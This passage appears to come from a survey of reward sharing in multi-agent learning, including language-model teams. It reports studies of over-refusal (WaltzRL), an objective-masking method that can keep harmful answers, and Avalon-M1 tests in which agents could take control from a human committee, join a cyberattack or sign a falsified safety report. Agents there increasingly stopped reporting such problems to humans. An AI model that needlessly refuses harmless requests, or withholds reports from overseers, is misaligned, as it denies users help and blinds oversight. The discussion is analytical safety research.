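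The controller is a weak stand-in for a team reward because it has to search the huge set of joint actions. Christoffersen and colleagues did not test separate policies trained on the summed reward. They also designed the possible contracts by hand. In Cleanup, for example, the contracts differed only in the payment for each piece of waste removed, which could range from 0 to 0.2.

### Agreeing on the size of an incentive

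*MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of how large a reward agents send each other. Despite its name, it has no central mediator. It builds on an earlier protocol, MATE, in which agents send each other *tokens*, extra rewards of size T. An agent sends tokens to its neighbours when a step turns out at least as well as its value estimate predicted. A neighbour replies with another token if its own step, counting the token it received, was good enough, and with a penalty of the same size if not. Sending a token doesn't reduce the sender's own reward, so tokens add reward to the system instead of moving it between agents.

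The right token size depends on the game. A token of 1 worked well in several versions of the Coin Game, where taking another agent's coin harms that agent, but failed when Altmann and colleagues scaled the rewards down. Unequal tokens also reduced cooperation. Two agents did better when both used 1 or both used 2 than when one used 1 and the other used 2.

In MEDIATE, each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and regularly changes it by

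0.1 × (relative change in its average value estimate) × |lowest reward so far|

If the estimate rises from 2 to 3 and the lowest reward was −2, the token grows by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1. The last factor scales the token to the units of the reward, but it also means an agent whose lowest reward is zero never changes its token. When estimates are negative, a fall from −2 to −3 also counts as a 50% increase, so the token grows as the estimate gets worse.

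The agents then average their tokens without revealing them. An agent with a token of 1 might split it into 5, −7 and 3, keep one part and send the others to its neighbours. Each agent passes on only the sum of the parts it holds, and these sums are enough to calculate the average. Each agent makes its next change starting from the agreed token in the MEDIATE-S version, or from its own previous token in MEDIATE-I.

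The table gives results over eight runs. The Coin Game columns show the share of coins that agents collected in their own colour, and the Harvest column shows total reward:

| Method | Coin Game, 2 agents, small rewards | Coin Game, 6 agents | Harvest, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,220 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,177 |
| Own tokens, no agreement | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1,204 |
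| MEDIATE-I | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1,232 |
| MEDIATE-S | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1,212 |

Agents without incentives took coins about as often as if they ignored the colours. With six agents, separately adjusted tokens hardly helped, but agreement made a large difference. In Harvest, however, learning without incentives beat MATE and came within the margin of error of both versions of MEDIATE.

In MEDIATE, each agent pursues its own shaped reward and nothing maximises a measure of welfare, so the designer has to check separately whether the group does better. Altmann and colleagues say that the updates can be unstable, are sensitive to outliers and depend on good value estimates, and they have not tested agents that break the protocol. An agent that entered an enormous token would raise the average for everybody, and the protocol's secrecy would hide which agent had done it.

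### Who pays and who can refuse

| Scheme | Who pays | Who can refuse | What somebody must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-leader mediator | Nobody, apart from transfers at the end | Nobody | The state and all rewards |
| AI Economist | Agents, according to income | Nobody | Incomes, for the tax itself |
| Contracts | Whoever the contract names | Any agent, before play | The state and usually all actions |
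| MEDIATE | Nobody | Not tested | Own values, plus shares of others' tokens |

As with mediators, the right to refuse a contract doesn't prevent an unequal split. A tax can redistribute the gains, but the agents who lose by it can't leave. Karten and colleagues tried a compromise in which workers vote each year on whether to replace the planner, so a majority can remove the planner but a single worker still can't opt out.

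### Signs of failure

As with learned weights, cycling shows up in the logs as the rule and welfare swinging together. To check for it, a designer can freeze the rule and let the agents keep learning. If welfare then falls, the earlier score depended on agents that hadn't finished adapting.

Gaming can be harder to spot, because the planner's score may still look good. Zheng and colleagues found it by comparing the tax that agents paid with what they would have owed on the same income spread evenly over the years. Contracts carry a similar risk. Waste in Cleanup appears by itself, but if agents could produce it, paying them for each piece removed would reward littering. Designers who use tokens should measure welfare from the original rewards alone, since agents can hand each other tokens without giving anything up.

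A learned rule may also suit only the population it was trained with. Zheng and colleagues' planner set different taxes depending on whether the most skilled builders lived near the resources. They see this as adaptability, but it also means a tax schedule learned in one setting may be wrong for another. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with a planner that infers hidden traits, such as skills, from agents' behaviour and trains on a learned model of their responses. In tests on taxes, teamwork and facility placement, it earned more reward with fewer interactions than standard methods. The method assumes each agent's traits stay fixed, so it helps less when those traits change.

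A more direct check is to apply the frozen rule to newly trained agents with different skills or in different numbers. This used to be slow, but a faster version of the AI Economist's simulation, EconoJax, trains 100 agents in fifteen minutes, where the original took several days, according to *JaxMARL-BC* (2026).

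## Using shared rewards to train teams of language models

Developers increasingly run several copies of a language model as a team, which again raises the questions of what to reward and whom to credit. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token counts as an action. The reward usually comes only when the answer is complete, so a common method has the model attempt a task several times and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, based on how that attempt's score compares with the average. If four attempts score 0, 0, 0 and 1, every token in the last attempt gets 0.75 and every other token gets −0.25. This assigns credit crudely even for one model, and more so for a team, where the same number applies to many more tokens.

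### Paying one model to improve another's answers

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests often refuses harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to steal someone's heart. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, a method that trains two agents to reduce both unsafe answers and needless refusals. The conversation agent answers the user, and the feedback agent labels the answer as unsafe, needlessly refusing or neither. If the feedback agent finds a fault, it writes advice and the conversation agent revises the answer. Both agents start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and the experiments allow one revision.

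The conversation agent's reward is 1 if another language model judges its answer to be neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. This is equivalent to taking either the minimum or the product of two scores of 0 or 1, one for safety and one for avoiding needless refusal. The designer still influences the relative weight of the two faults by choosing the training prompts. More attack prompts would give safety more weight without changing the formula.

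The feedback agent's reward is

α × improvement × label + λ × label + γ × format

where α, λ and γ are fixed weights. "Label" is 1 if the agent's labels match the judge's, and "format" is 1 if a program can read its output. "Improvement" is the conversation agent's reward after the revision minus its reward before. Turning an unsafe answer into a good one earns +1, and advice that changes nothing earns 0. This is a difference reward, and an easy one to compute, because the first answer is what the user would have received without the feedback agent.

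Training has two stages. In the first, only the feedback agent learns, while there are still plenty of faults to find. In the second, both agents learn together and λ drops to zero, because most first answers are good by then and an agent rewarded for correct labels could do well by rarely reporting a fault.

As written, the formula never penalises advice that spoils a good answer, although Zhang and colleagues intend the improvement term to do so. A revision happens only if the feedback agent reports a fault. If the first answer was good, that report is wrong, so "label" is 0 and cancels the −1. In the second stage, the agent therefore gets the same reward for a false alarm as for correctly leaving the answer alone, and reporting a fault can raise its reward but never lower it. This may be why feedback became more frequent on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that models tend to refuse.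 It rose from 30% of answers before joint training to 43% after, although the first answers had improved.

The results are still good. The table gives averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless questions. The filter is Llama Guard 4, which replaces suspicious answers with refusals:

| Method | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
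| Conversation agent trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Conversation agent trained alone, with filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Both agents, untrained | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Untrained model given standard advice based on correct labels | 7.0% | 16.6% |
| Only the feedback agent trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The changes are larger on individual test sets. Unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak, and needless refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench. But training the conversation agent alone removes most of the needless refusals. The second agent mainly helps against attacks, where it cuts unsafe answers from 12.2% to 3.7%.

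Zhang and colleagues compare WaltzRL with the standard advice and conclude that detailed feedback matters, especially for getting a model to answer. But that comparison also includes the benefit of training the conversation agent. When the conversation agent is untrained in both cases, the learned advice is better by only about two points on each measure.

They also rewarded the feedback agent for the quality of the revised answer instead of the improvement. Unsafe answers rose to 8.4%, while refusals fell slightly to 6.7%. The improvement reward thus made the system much safer, with slightly more refusals. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests, the trained feedback agent intervened only 6.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% before training, so most users would not have to wait for a revision.

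### Letting one preference lose for a while

WaltzRL counts an answer with either fault as a failure. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does almost the opposite and accepts a loss on one preference if the others gain enough. Its method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), treats preferences such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as agents in a negotiation, though only one language model learns. Methods like MGDA stop at points where no small change improves every objective. PLC aims to get past these points, since a temporary loss on one preference might lead to a better outcome on all of them.

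For each token, PLC estimates a separate advantage Aₖ for every preference k. Ordinary weighted training would add up wₖAₖ. PLC adds up

wₖ × mₖ × Aₖ

where the *mask* mₖ is normally 1. If the token is bad for preference k but the others gain on balance, the mask becomes

mₖ = 2 / (1 + exp(Sₖ / τ))

Sₖ is the weighted gain of the other preferences, and τ sets how quickly the mask falls towards zero as that gain rises. With two preferences, Sₖ is the other preference's advantage.

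Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights, and a token's advantage is 1 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness. The ordinary weighted sum is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so training discourages the token. With τ at 0.05, the mask on harmlessness is practically zero, so the total becomes +0.5 and training encourages the token.

Tan and colleagues tested PLC on Llama-3.1-8B with conversations from Anthropic's public dataset. Another language model graded its answers 5.7 for helpfulness and 9.3 for harmlessness, compared with 5.2 and 8.9 for GAPO, a method based on MGDA. Removing the mask leaves an ordinary weighted sum, and the rewards then levelled off much lower. PLC also had the highest average with a smaller model.

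The temperature τ has a large effect on the balance between objectives. In a test with humour and helpfulness, τ = 0.05 gave scores of 1.69 for humour and 0.83 for helpfulness, while τ = 0.01 gave 0.97 and 1.71. The totals are nearly equal. This is a problem for someone who chose the preference weights carefully, because a technical setting can reverse which objective scores higher.

The more serious problem for a safety objective is that the mask depends only on the others' gains. In the example above, a harmlessness advantage of −100 would disappear just as −2 did.

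The loss need not be temporary either. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the first is 2 points more helpful than the second but 6 points less harmless. With equal weights, the ordinary sum favours the second answer by 2 points, so training settles on always giving it. PLC settles on giving the harmful answer one time in four. At that rate, the advantages are

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total under PLC |
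|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | −4.5 | 0.75 |
| Safe | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

PLC ignores both negative numbers, so training favors neither answer and the model stops changing. If the model gave the harmful answer less often, training would make that answer more frequent again.

Tan and colleagues prove that the leniency eventually fades, but the proof assumes that the advantages become less variable as training settles. That assumption fails in this example because the two preferences conflict permanently. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the mask could stay active for long periods and suggest reducing it on a schedule. A designer could also fix the mask for harmlessness at 1, which would restore the safe answer in the example while still allowing leniency on the other preferences.

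The experiments show no such harm. PLC scored higher on harmlessness than the other methods for combining preferences, whether the language model or the reward model used in training did the scoring. However, these scores are averages over many conversations, so they could be high even if PLC gave bad answers to a few dangerous requests.

### Learning who should talk to whom

Teams of language models can also waste effort by talking too much. In Agent Q-Mix, which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, introduce, the language models stay as they are. A small network learns how three of them should communicate, and a fourth model then writes the final answer. In every round, each agent picks one of six actions:

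- work alone;
- send its message to everybody;
- question one other agent;
- collect everybody's messages;
- pass its work to the next agent for checking;
- debate with a partner.

These choices together determine who receives whose messages. The agents learn to make these choices with a QMIX mixer.

The team reward combines accuracy and cost. In the tests with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it was

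1.25 × accuracy − 0.10 × (tokens used / 10,000)

with the cost capped at 0.10. This makes 10,000 tokens worth eight percentage points of accuracy, and any tokens beyond that are free. The designer, not the mixer, chose this exchange rate.

Training took 50 attempts in each of three subject areas, with 15 example problems per area. The table gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks in coding, reasoning and mathematics:

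| Method | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering directly | 48.7% | 52.7% |
| Debate among models | 55.5% | 54.0% |
| GTD, which generates the whole communication plan centrally | 60.4% | 62.7% |
| AutoGen, an agent framework | 68.6% | 63.4% |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| Agent Q-Mix | 72.7% | 66.9% |

Several of the benchmarks are small. Three of the mathematics tests have 30 problems each, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, an additional test of very hard questions, Agent Q-Mix scored 20.8% and the next-best methods scored 19.2%, a difference of four answers out of 250.

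The reduction in token use is clearer. On MMLU-Pro, a reasoning test, Agent Q-Mix used 112,000 tokens, while other multi-agent methods used between 471,000 and 2.7 million. When Jiang and colleagues replaced one of the three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, compared with 10 for AutoGen, because the other agents largely cut off communication with it.

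These results don't show that a mixing network was necessary, because Jiang and colleagues did not replace the mixer with VDN's sum or with independent learners. They did vary the team size, the number of examples, the reward weights and the number of rounds. The learned behaviour also looks simple. On mathematics, the agents mostly sent messages to everybody, and on one of the coding tests they often worked alone. A fixed rule for each subject might provide much of the benefit.

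### One advantage for everybody

The simplest scheme gives the whole team one score and every token the same credit. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train teams in which one agent acts as chief executive, plans the work and hires up to eight specialists. The agents write on a message board, share files and can read the full record of each other's work. They all run on the same 120-billion-parameter network, so a "data engineer" differs from a "quantitative analyst" only in its instructions and in what it has seen.

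A team's return is the sum of its members' rewards. Sixteen teams attempt the same task, and comparing their returns gives each team a single advantage. This advantage applies to every token the team's members wrote, including tokens in work the team later discarded.

The method can work because useless steps occur in good and bad attempts alike, so their advantages cancel out over many attempts. However, the shared reward is noisy. If nine agents each add an equal and independent amount of luck to the team's score, the variance of the score is nine times that of one agent's share, and finding out whether an agent's action helped takes roughly nine times as many attempts. Zarov and colleagues used large batches, which grew from 200 to 900 groups of attempts. They say it is unclear whether the approach would work for teams of hundreds of agents.

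A shared reward doesn't by itself favour working in parallel, since a slow solution earns as much as a fast one. Each attempt therefore has a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Many tasks give partial credit, such as the share of a program's tests that pass, so a team that gets more done before the limit earns more. A team also loses reward if it hires fewer specialists than it is allowed to, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have learned to build teams without that penalty.

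After 200 training steps, Avalon-M1-Mini teams with up to eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and the average gain over all 16 was 3.6 points. Two other models did worse as teams than alone on 12 of the 16. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, comes from the same base model as Avalon-M1-Mini, so training seems to have taught Avalon's agents to work together, or at least to use this particular set of tools.

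The eight-specialist team did worse than the single agent at coding. On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software, the team solved 23.5% of the tasks and the single agent 27.5%. A team with up to two specialists solved 35.3%, but the test has only 51 tasks. Zarov and colleagues cite an earlier report by Anthropic that most coding suits teams poorly because the agents' tasks depend on one another.

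### Teamwork or more computation?

A team of nine writes far more text than one agent, and more text often means better answers. Zarov and colleagues therefore added two comparisons on 14 of the benchmarks. In the first, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. In the second, eight agents tried the task separately, and another copy of the model picked the best answer.

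| Benchmark | One agent | Team of up to eight specialists | One agent, same tokens | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Web research reports (DRACO) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
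| Average of all 14 | 52.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |

Giving the single agent more tokens recovered about four fifths of the team's gain on the 11 benchmarks where the team did better, and about nine tenths over all 14. Eight separate attempts, with a model selecting among them, also came within a point of the team on average. They did especially well on BrowseComp, where one lucky search can find the answer and the selecting model can recognise it. Teams did better on JobBench, where agents can divide the work and combine the parts.

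Even the small remaining advantage may come partly from the training. About 90% of the training tokens came from teams, so the model had much less practice working alone. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same budget for comparison.

### The same score in less time

The clearest benefit of the teams is speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated how long each attempt would take if every agent read 15,000 tokens a second and wrote 50, and added the measured running time of the agents' tools. An agent that needs a message from another agent must wait for it, so an attempt takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps.

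At 50 tokens a second, one agent needs 30 minutes to write 90,000 tokens. Three agents that write 30,000 each at the same time need ten minutes, plus the time they take to coordinate. On average, the eight-specialist teams took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens. On an olympiad proof, for example, they took 48 minutes instead of 132. They also took just over half as long as the eight separate attempts, where selection can start only after the slowest attempt finishes. These times are calculated, and a user would see the benefit only with enough hardware to run all the agents at once.

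Short tasks don't give teams enough time to make up for the time they spend on hiring and planning. In a test on web research reports, teams did worse than a single agent when given three minutes to work and better when given five or more. On EdgeBench, a set of engineering and research problems that can run for 12 hours, teams of up to two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes but finished only about one point ahead. The eight-specialist team ended slightly behind the single agent.

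### Training only the orchestrator

The developers of Kimi K2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, avoid most of the credit problem. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers train only the *orchestrator*, the agent that divides up the work, and freeze the agents that carry it out. They did this because credit among several learning agents is ambiguous and training them together was unstable. The frozen agents are then part of the orchestrator's environment, so no learning rule has to split the reward among them.

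The drawback is that the frozen agents can't adapt to working in a team. Avalon's specialists apparently did adapt. During training, the share of teams in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share in which specialists planned or offered help rose from 10% to about 60%. WaltzRL gives more direct evidence for training every agent. Needless refusals were almost twice as common when only the feedback agent learned as when both agents did.

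Zarov and colleagues showed that a team can learn without individual credit, as IPPO and MAPPO agents do in games. They did not train a version of Avalon with frozen specialists, so their results don't show whether training the specialists is better than freezing them.

### Behaviour that the shared reward leaves out

Ivanov and colleagues' objection that adding up rewards doesn't make agents better at cooperating also applies to language models. Zarov and colleagues had copies of the model play games in which each copy had its own payoff. In a public good game, the players contributed 81% of their money at training step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half at the end. When they could punish each other, they contributed at least 94% throughout. In another game, six of eight players had to take a risk together to earn the highest payoff. The share who took it fell from 98% to 56% during training,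 and the players reasoned more and more about the danger that others would not join in.

Zarov and colleagues ran three further tests to see whether the agents would do something harmful or report a problem to people outside the team. They ran each test 30 times at each of ten points in training.

| Scenario | Harmful action | Reports to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control from a human committee | Nobody took it in 300 runs | In every run at step 50, in at most 7% from step 100 |
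| Other agents urge them to join a cyberattack | Nobody joined | In 77% of runs at step 50, in at most 3% from step 150 |
| Managers want a falsified safety report signed | At least 99% of agents refused | By 68% of agents at step 50, about 37% at steps 165–170 and 53% at step 200 |

The agents almost always continued to refuse. In the first two scenarios, reporting fell early and did not recover. In the third, it fell and then recovered, with no significant change overall. The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the takeover scenario, about nine in ten still considered taking control at the end of training and decided against it, but they hardly ever told the human inspector about the opportunity. An overseer who relied on such agents to report problems would receive almost no reports, even though each agent was behaving well.

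Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but their experiments do not isolate the cause. The time limit may also have contributed, since reporting takes time away from the task. Reinforcement learning on these tasks could also have reduced reporting, even without a team. Training a single agent on the same tasks would help show whether the shared reward is responsible. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding reports to outsiders.

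## Testing the scheme against simpler methods

Avalon-M1's teams lost most of their advantage once a single agent could write as many tokens as a team. A learned weighting, mixer or mediator needs a similar check, because a gain over one weak baseline can come from better tuning, extra computation, a stronger learning rule or luck. To test whether the learned component is responsible for the gain, a designer can replace it with something simpler, keep everything else the same and train again.

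The designer has to choose one measure beforehand and score every version with it. If the scheme learns its weights, that measure can't depend on them.

### The comparisons in order

1. *Independent learners.* Train each agent with IPPO on the team reward. If this does as well as the full scheme, the task doesn't need a special method of assigning credit.
2. *A shared critic.* MAPPO adds a value estimate that sees the whole team's situation. If it closes the gap, the benefit came from extra information during training and not from the way the scheme combines the agents' values.
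3. *A plain sum in place of the mixer.* VDN and QMIX can share everything except the way they combine Q-values, so this comparison isolates the nonlinear mixer.
4. *Equal fixed weights.* Adding guiding objectives may help by itself, even if nobody learns how to weigh them. PCMA's main comparisons stop at this step.
5. *The best fixed weights from a search.* The search gets as much computation as the learned method used, including the runs spent on tuning it. If fixed weights then do as well, the learned component has only found a good constant.
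6. *Random or identical weights.* If random weights work equally well, the agents needed variety but not learning. If every agent can use the average of the learned weights without loss, they didn't need variety either.
7. *The known optimum.* In a small game, someone can calculate the best possible result. This shows how much is left to gain, which comparisons between learned methods can't.

The sixth comparison also applies to components other than weights. When Jo and colleagues had their agents choose among several mixers at random, most of the gain disappeared.

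The equivalent baselines for a mediator are agents with no mediator, agents trained on the summed reward, and a simple fixed rule such as taking turns. Most mediator experiments have left out the comparison with summed-reward agents.

### IPPO, MAPPO and a better-tuned QMIX

Much of the evidence on these comparisons comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the set of battles used in many of the mixing experiments above. By 2020, most new methods for SMAC learned a joint value estimate for the team. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested IPPO on 16 SMAC maps with modest tuning. IPPO beat QMIX on three of the hard maps and two easy ones.

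That result shows that agents can win those battles without a mixer, but not that mixing does harm, because IPPO and QMIX also differ in their basic learning rule. PPO's clipping, which limits policy updates, was essential. Without it, independent learners did badly on all six maps in a follow-up test, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for its absence.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found that IPPO did better than MAPPO. On the corridor map, IPPO won 80% of its battles, while another group had reported 0% for MAPPO. On 6h_vs_8z, where six units face eight, the figures were 60% and 9%. A year later, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) reported 100% and 88% for MAPPO on the same two maps. Evidently, the same method can perform very differently depending on how well it is implemented.

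Yu and colleagues tried as many settings for QMIX as for the PPO methods, and ran each method with six seeds. The better of their two versions of MAPPO matched or beat QMIX's median win rate on all 23 maps, and IPPO did so on 21. On six football tasks, MAPPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts, compared with 3% to 16% for QMIX.

The shared critic added little on most StarCraft maps, but it helped in five-player Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.0 points out of 25, MAPPO 23.9 and VDN 23.8. With five, MAPPO averaged 23.0, VDN 21.3 and IPPO 20.8.

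Then QMIX recovered. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, left its mixing formula alone and tuned its *hyperparameters*, the settings that a designer chooses before training. They changed the optimiser, which turns gradients into updates, made the networks larger and let the agents explore for longer. On 6h_vs_8z, reducing random exploration over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised the win rate by 38 percentage points. The table compares four of the hardest maps:

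| Map | QMIX before tuning | QMIX in Yu and colleagues | QMIX tuned for each map | MAPPO in Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 9% | 93% | 88% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 83% | 93% | 84% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 39% | 100% | 94% |

The columns come from different experiments, so small gaps between them aren't meaningful. But QMIX's result on 6h_vs_8z ranges from 0% to 93% depending on who ran it and with what settings. That range is larger than almost any improvement claimed for a new method.

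Hu and colleagues next tuned QMIX and the competing methods with the same kind of search, using one set of settings per method on all maps. Averaged over nine hard StarCraft maps and a hunting task, QMIX scored 94.9%, QPLEX 92.5%, VDN 91.2% and Weighted QMIX 90.5%. VDN uses a plain sum, so the gap between it and QMIX measures the value of the nonlinear mixer. Nearly all of that gap comes from one map, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where QMIX won 75% of battles and VDN 43%. On the other eight maps, QMIX averaged 96.8% and VDN 96.4%. Anyone using a mixer on similar tasks should therefore check whether a plain sum is enough.

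Even an equal search can disadvantage a method. To keep the networks similar in size, Hu and colleagues cut the critic of LICA, one of the methods compared, from about 29.7 million parameters to 0.39 million. LICA then averaged only 29%, which may be due more to the smaller critic than to the idea behind the method.

They also removed the restriction to non-negative weights from two actor-critic methods that use a mixer as their critic. These methods can choose actions without the restriction, yet they learned more slowly once it was removed. This test isolates the restriction's effect better than *Beyond Monotonicity* did, because that paper also changed other parts of the method. However, the test covers only tasks that suit a monotonic mixer.

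### When a test is easier than it looks

Winning on a benchmark is evidence of an ability only if the task requires that ability. *SMACv2* (2022) introduced a new version of the StarCraft benchmark because the original often failed this test. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) recounts that the developers of the new version had found that agents could win on many of the original maps using only the time step, without their observations. Such agents can carry out a memorised sequence of moves. The new version randomly varies the make-up of the teams, which makes memorised moves less useful.

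The problem also occurs outside StarCraft. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* tested "blind" agents, which receive neither observations nor the time step, in MaBrax, where several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body. The blind agents earned a substantial part of the reward in several configurations.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked at whether agents need memory, which should help if important facts are hidden from view. They trained IPPO and MAPPO with and without memory on 37 scenarios. Memory improved the results in 16 of them:

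| Type of scenario | Number tested | Memory helped |
|---|---|---|
| Simple particle tasks | 3 | 3 |
| StarCraft-style battles, original maps | 9 | 9 |
| StarCraft-style battles, newer maps | 3 | 3 |
| Robot control (MaBrax) | 5 | 1 |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | 16 | 0 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 |

Agents with memory do perform better in the battles, but they may be using it to count time steps rather than to remember what they have seen. A task also isn't necessarily easy just because memory doesn't improve results. Hanabi players clearly need to remember hints, so it's more likely that these learners failed to use their memory well.

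Tessera and colleagues also checked whether one agent's information helped predict another's actions. It did on six of the nine original maps and two of the three newer ones. The proportion is the same, so the redesign may not have made agents depend more on each other's information, though three newer maps are too few to be sure.

A designer can run a blind policy before any of the seven comparisons. If it scores almost as well as the full scheme, the task can't show much about credit assignment, and the designer needs a different task.

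### Where mixing helps now

Results on two recent benchmarks are more mixed than those on StarCraft. In *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, QMIX beat independent Q-learning in several scenarios. Because the two methods are closely related, this is good evidence that learning a joint value can help. IPPO and MAPPO were strong in most scenarios, and IPPO beat MAPPO in three. *TABX* cites earlier findings that a critic with more information may give misleading estimates or generalise poorly.

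Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared 11 methods on tasks without opponents. The table shows two mixing methods next to MAPPO and MAA2C, a simpler actor-critic method that also has a shared critic. Higher is better:

| Task | Agents | QMIX | QPLEX | MAPPO | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Pong, from images | 2 | 199.6 | 197.8 | 13.2 | −0.3 |
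| Foraging on a 12 × 12 grid | 2 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Foraging on a 30 × 30 grid | 7 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Spread | 4 | −1,278 | −767 | −971 | −1,190 |
| Spread | 8 | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,926 | −5,962 |
| Pressure Plate | 4 | −211 | −652 | −136 | −282 |
| Pressure Plate | 6 | −3,462 | −5,184 | −494 | −547 |

The mixing methods are competitive in small teams but fall behind in larger ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that value decomposition tends to settle on poor policies as the number of agents grows. The table is consistent with that, but the mixer may not be the cause. Their benchmark omits VDN and independent Q-learning, which are the comparisons that would isolate the mixer's effect. QMIX and QPLEX also reuse old experience, while MAPPO and MAA2C learn only from recent experience, and either approach may scale badly for reasons unrelated to mixing. MAT-DEC,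 an actor-critic method without a mixer, scored 200.0 in Cooperative Pong, so QMIX's success there doesn't show that the task needs a mixer.

An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) by Papoudakis, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, concluded that value decomposition needs fairly frequent rewards. Papadopoulos and colleagues disagree with this too, and point to tasks with rare rewards in which QPLEX or QMIX learned good policies. In one of them, foraging with three agents on a 9 × 9 grid, QPLEX averaged 0.60 with a spread of 0.49. A spread that wide suggests that some runs succeeded and others learned almost nothing. The result shows that value decomposition can work with rare rewards, but not that it does so reliably.

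The type of task seems to matter as much as team size, since plain QMIX failed in Tao and colleagues' hunting task when the penalty for striking alone was large. A mixer is most worth trying with a small team, a limited set of actions, and rewards that mostly add up across agents. Even then, VDN should run alongside it, since VDN suits the same conditions.

### Measuring the distance from the best result

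A scheme can beat every baseline and still be poor, because the baselines may all be poor. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore built maintenance problems small enough to solve almost exactly. Each problem has up to four components that wear out, and one agent per component decides when to inspect or repair it. The system works as long as at least k components do, so a four-component system needs all of them when k = 4 and any one of them when k = 1.

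The reference values came from SARSOP, a planning method that computes upper and lower bounds on the best achievable value. On average, decentralised agents fell short of the reference by 0.3% when all four components were essential and by 10.3% when one was enough. In the second case, the best method, which had a shared critic, still fell short by 6.3%. The agents beat well-tuned maintenance rules throughout, so comparing them only with those rules would not have revealed the 10% loss.

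A two-component example shows why spare components make coordination harder. Suppose both components have broken, each repair subtracts 1 from the team reward, and system failure subtracts 10. The system works if at least one component does. The total reward is −10 if nobody repairs, −1 if one agent does and −2 if both do. Each agent's best choice depends on what the other does at the same moment, as in the crossing example, and a monotonic mixer can't represent that. In its best fit to equally sampled outcomes, repairing is never worse than waiting, so both agents repair and the team gets −2 instead of −1. Bhustali and colleagues reach the same conclusion about value decomposition from their own matrix game.

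Some of the 10% loss may come from the agents' limited information rather than from a failure of learning. The reference planner sees every component, while each agent sees only its own, so even perfect decentralised agents might not match the planner's performance. To measure the two losses separately, a designer would also have to calculate the best decentralised policy, which is practical only for very small problems.

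### Scoring a set of trade-offs

When a scheme produces several policies for people to choose from, its result is a set of points instead of a single score. Hypervolume and expected utility are the usual ways to compare such sets.

Hypervolume is again the area that the points cover, measured from a reference point. If the reference point is (0, 0), two policies that score (3, 1) and (1, 3) on speed and safety each cover a rectangle of area 3. The rectangles overlap by 1, so together they cover 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. A third policy at (2, 2) adds the square between 1 and 2 on both axes, which raises the hypervolume to 6.

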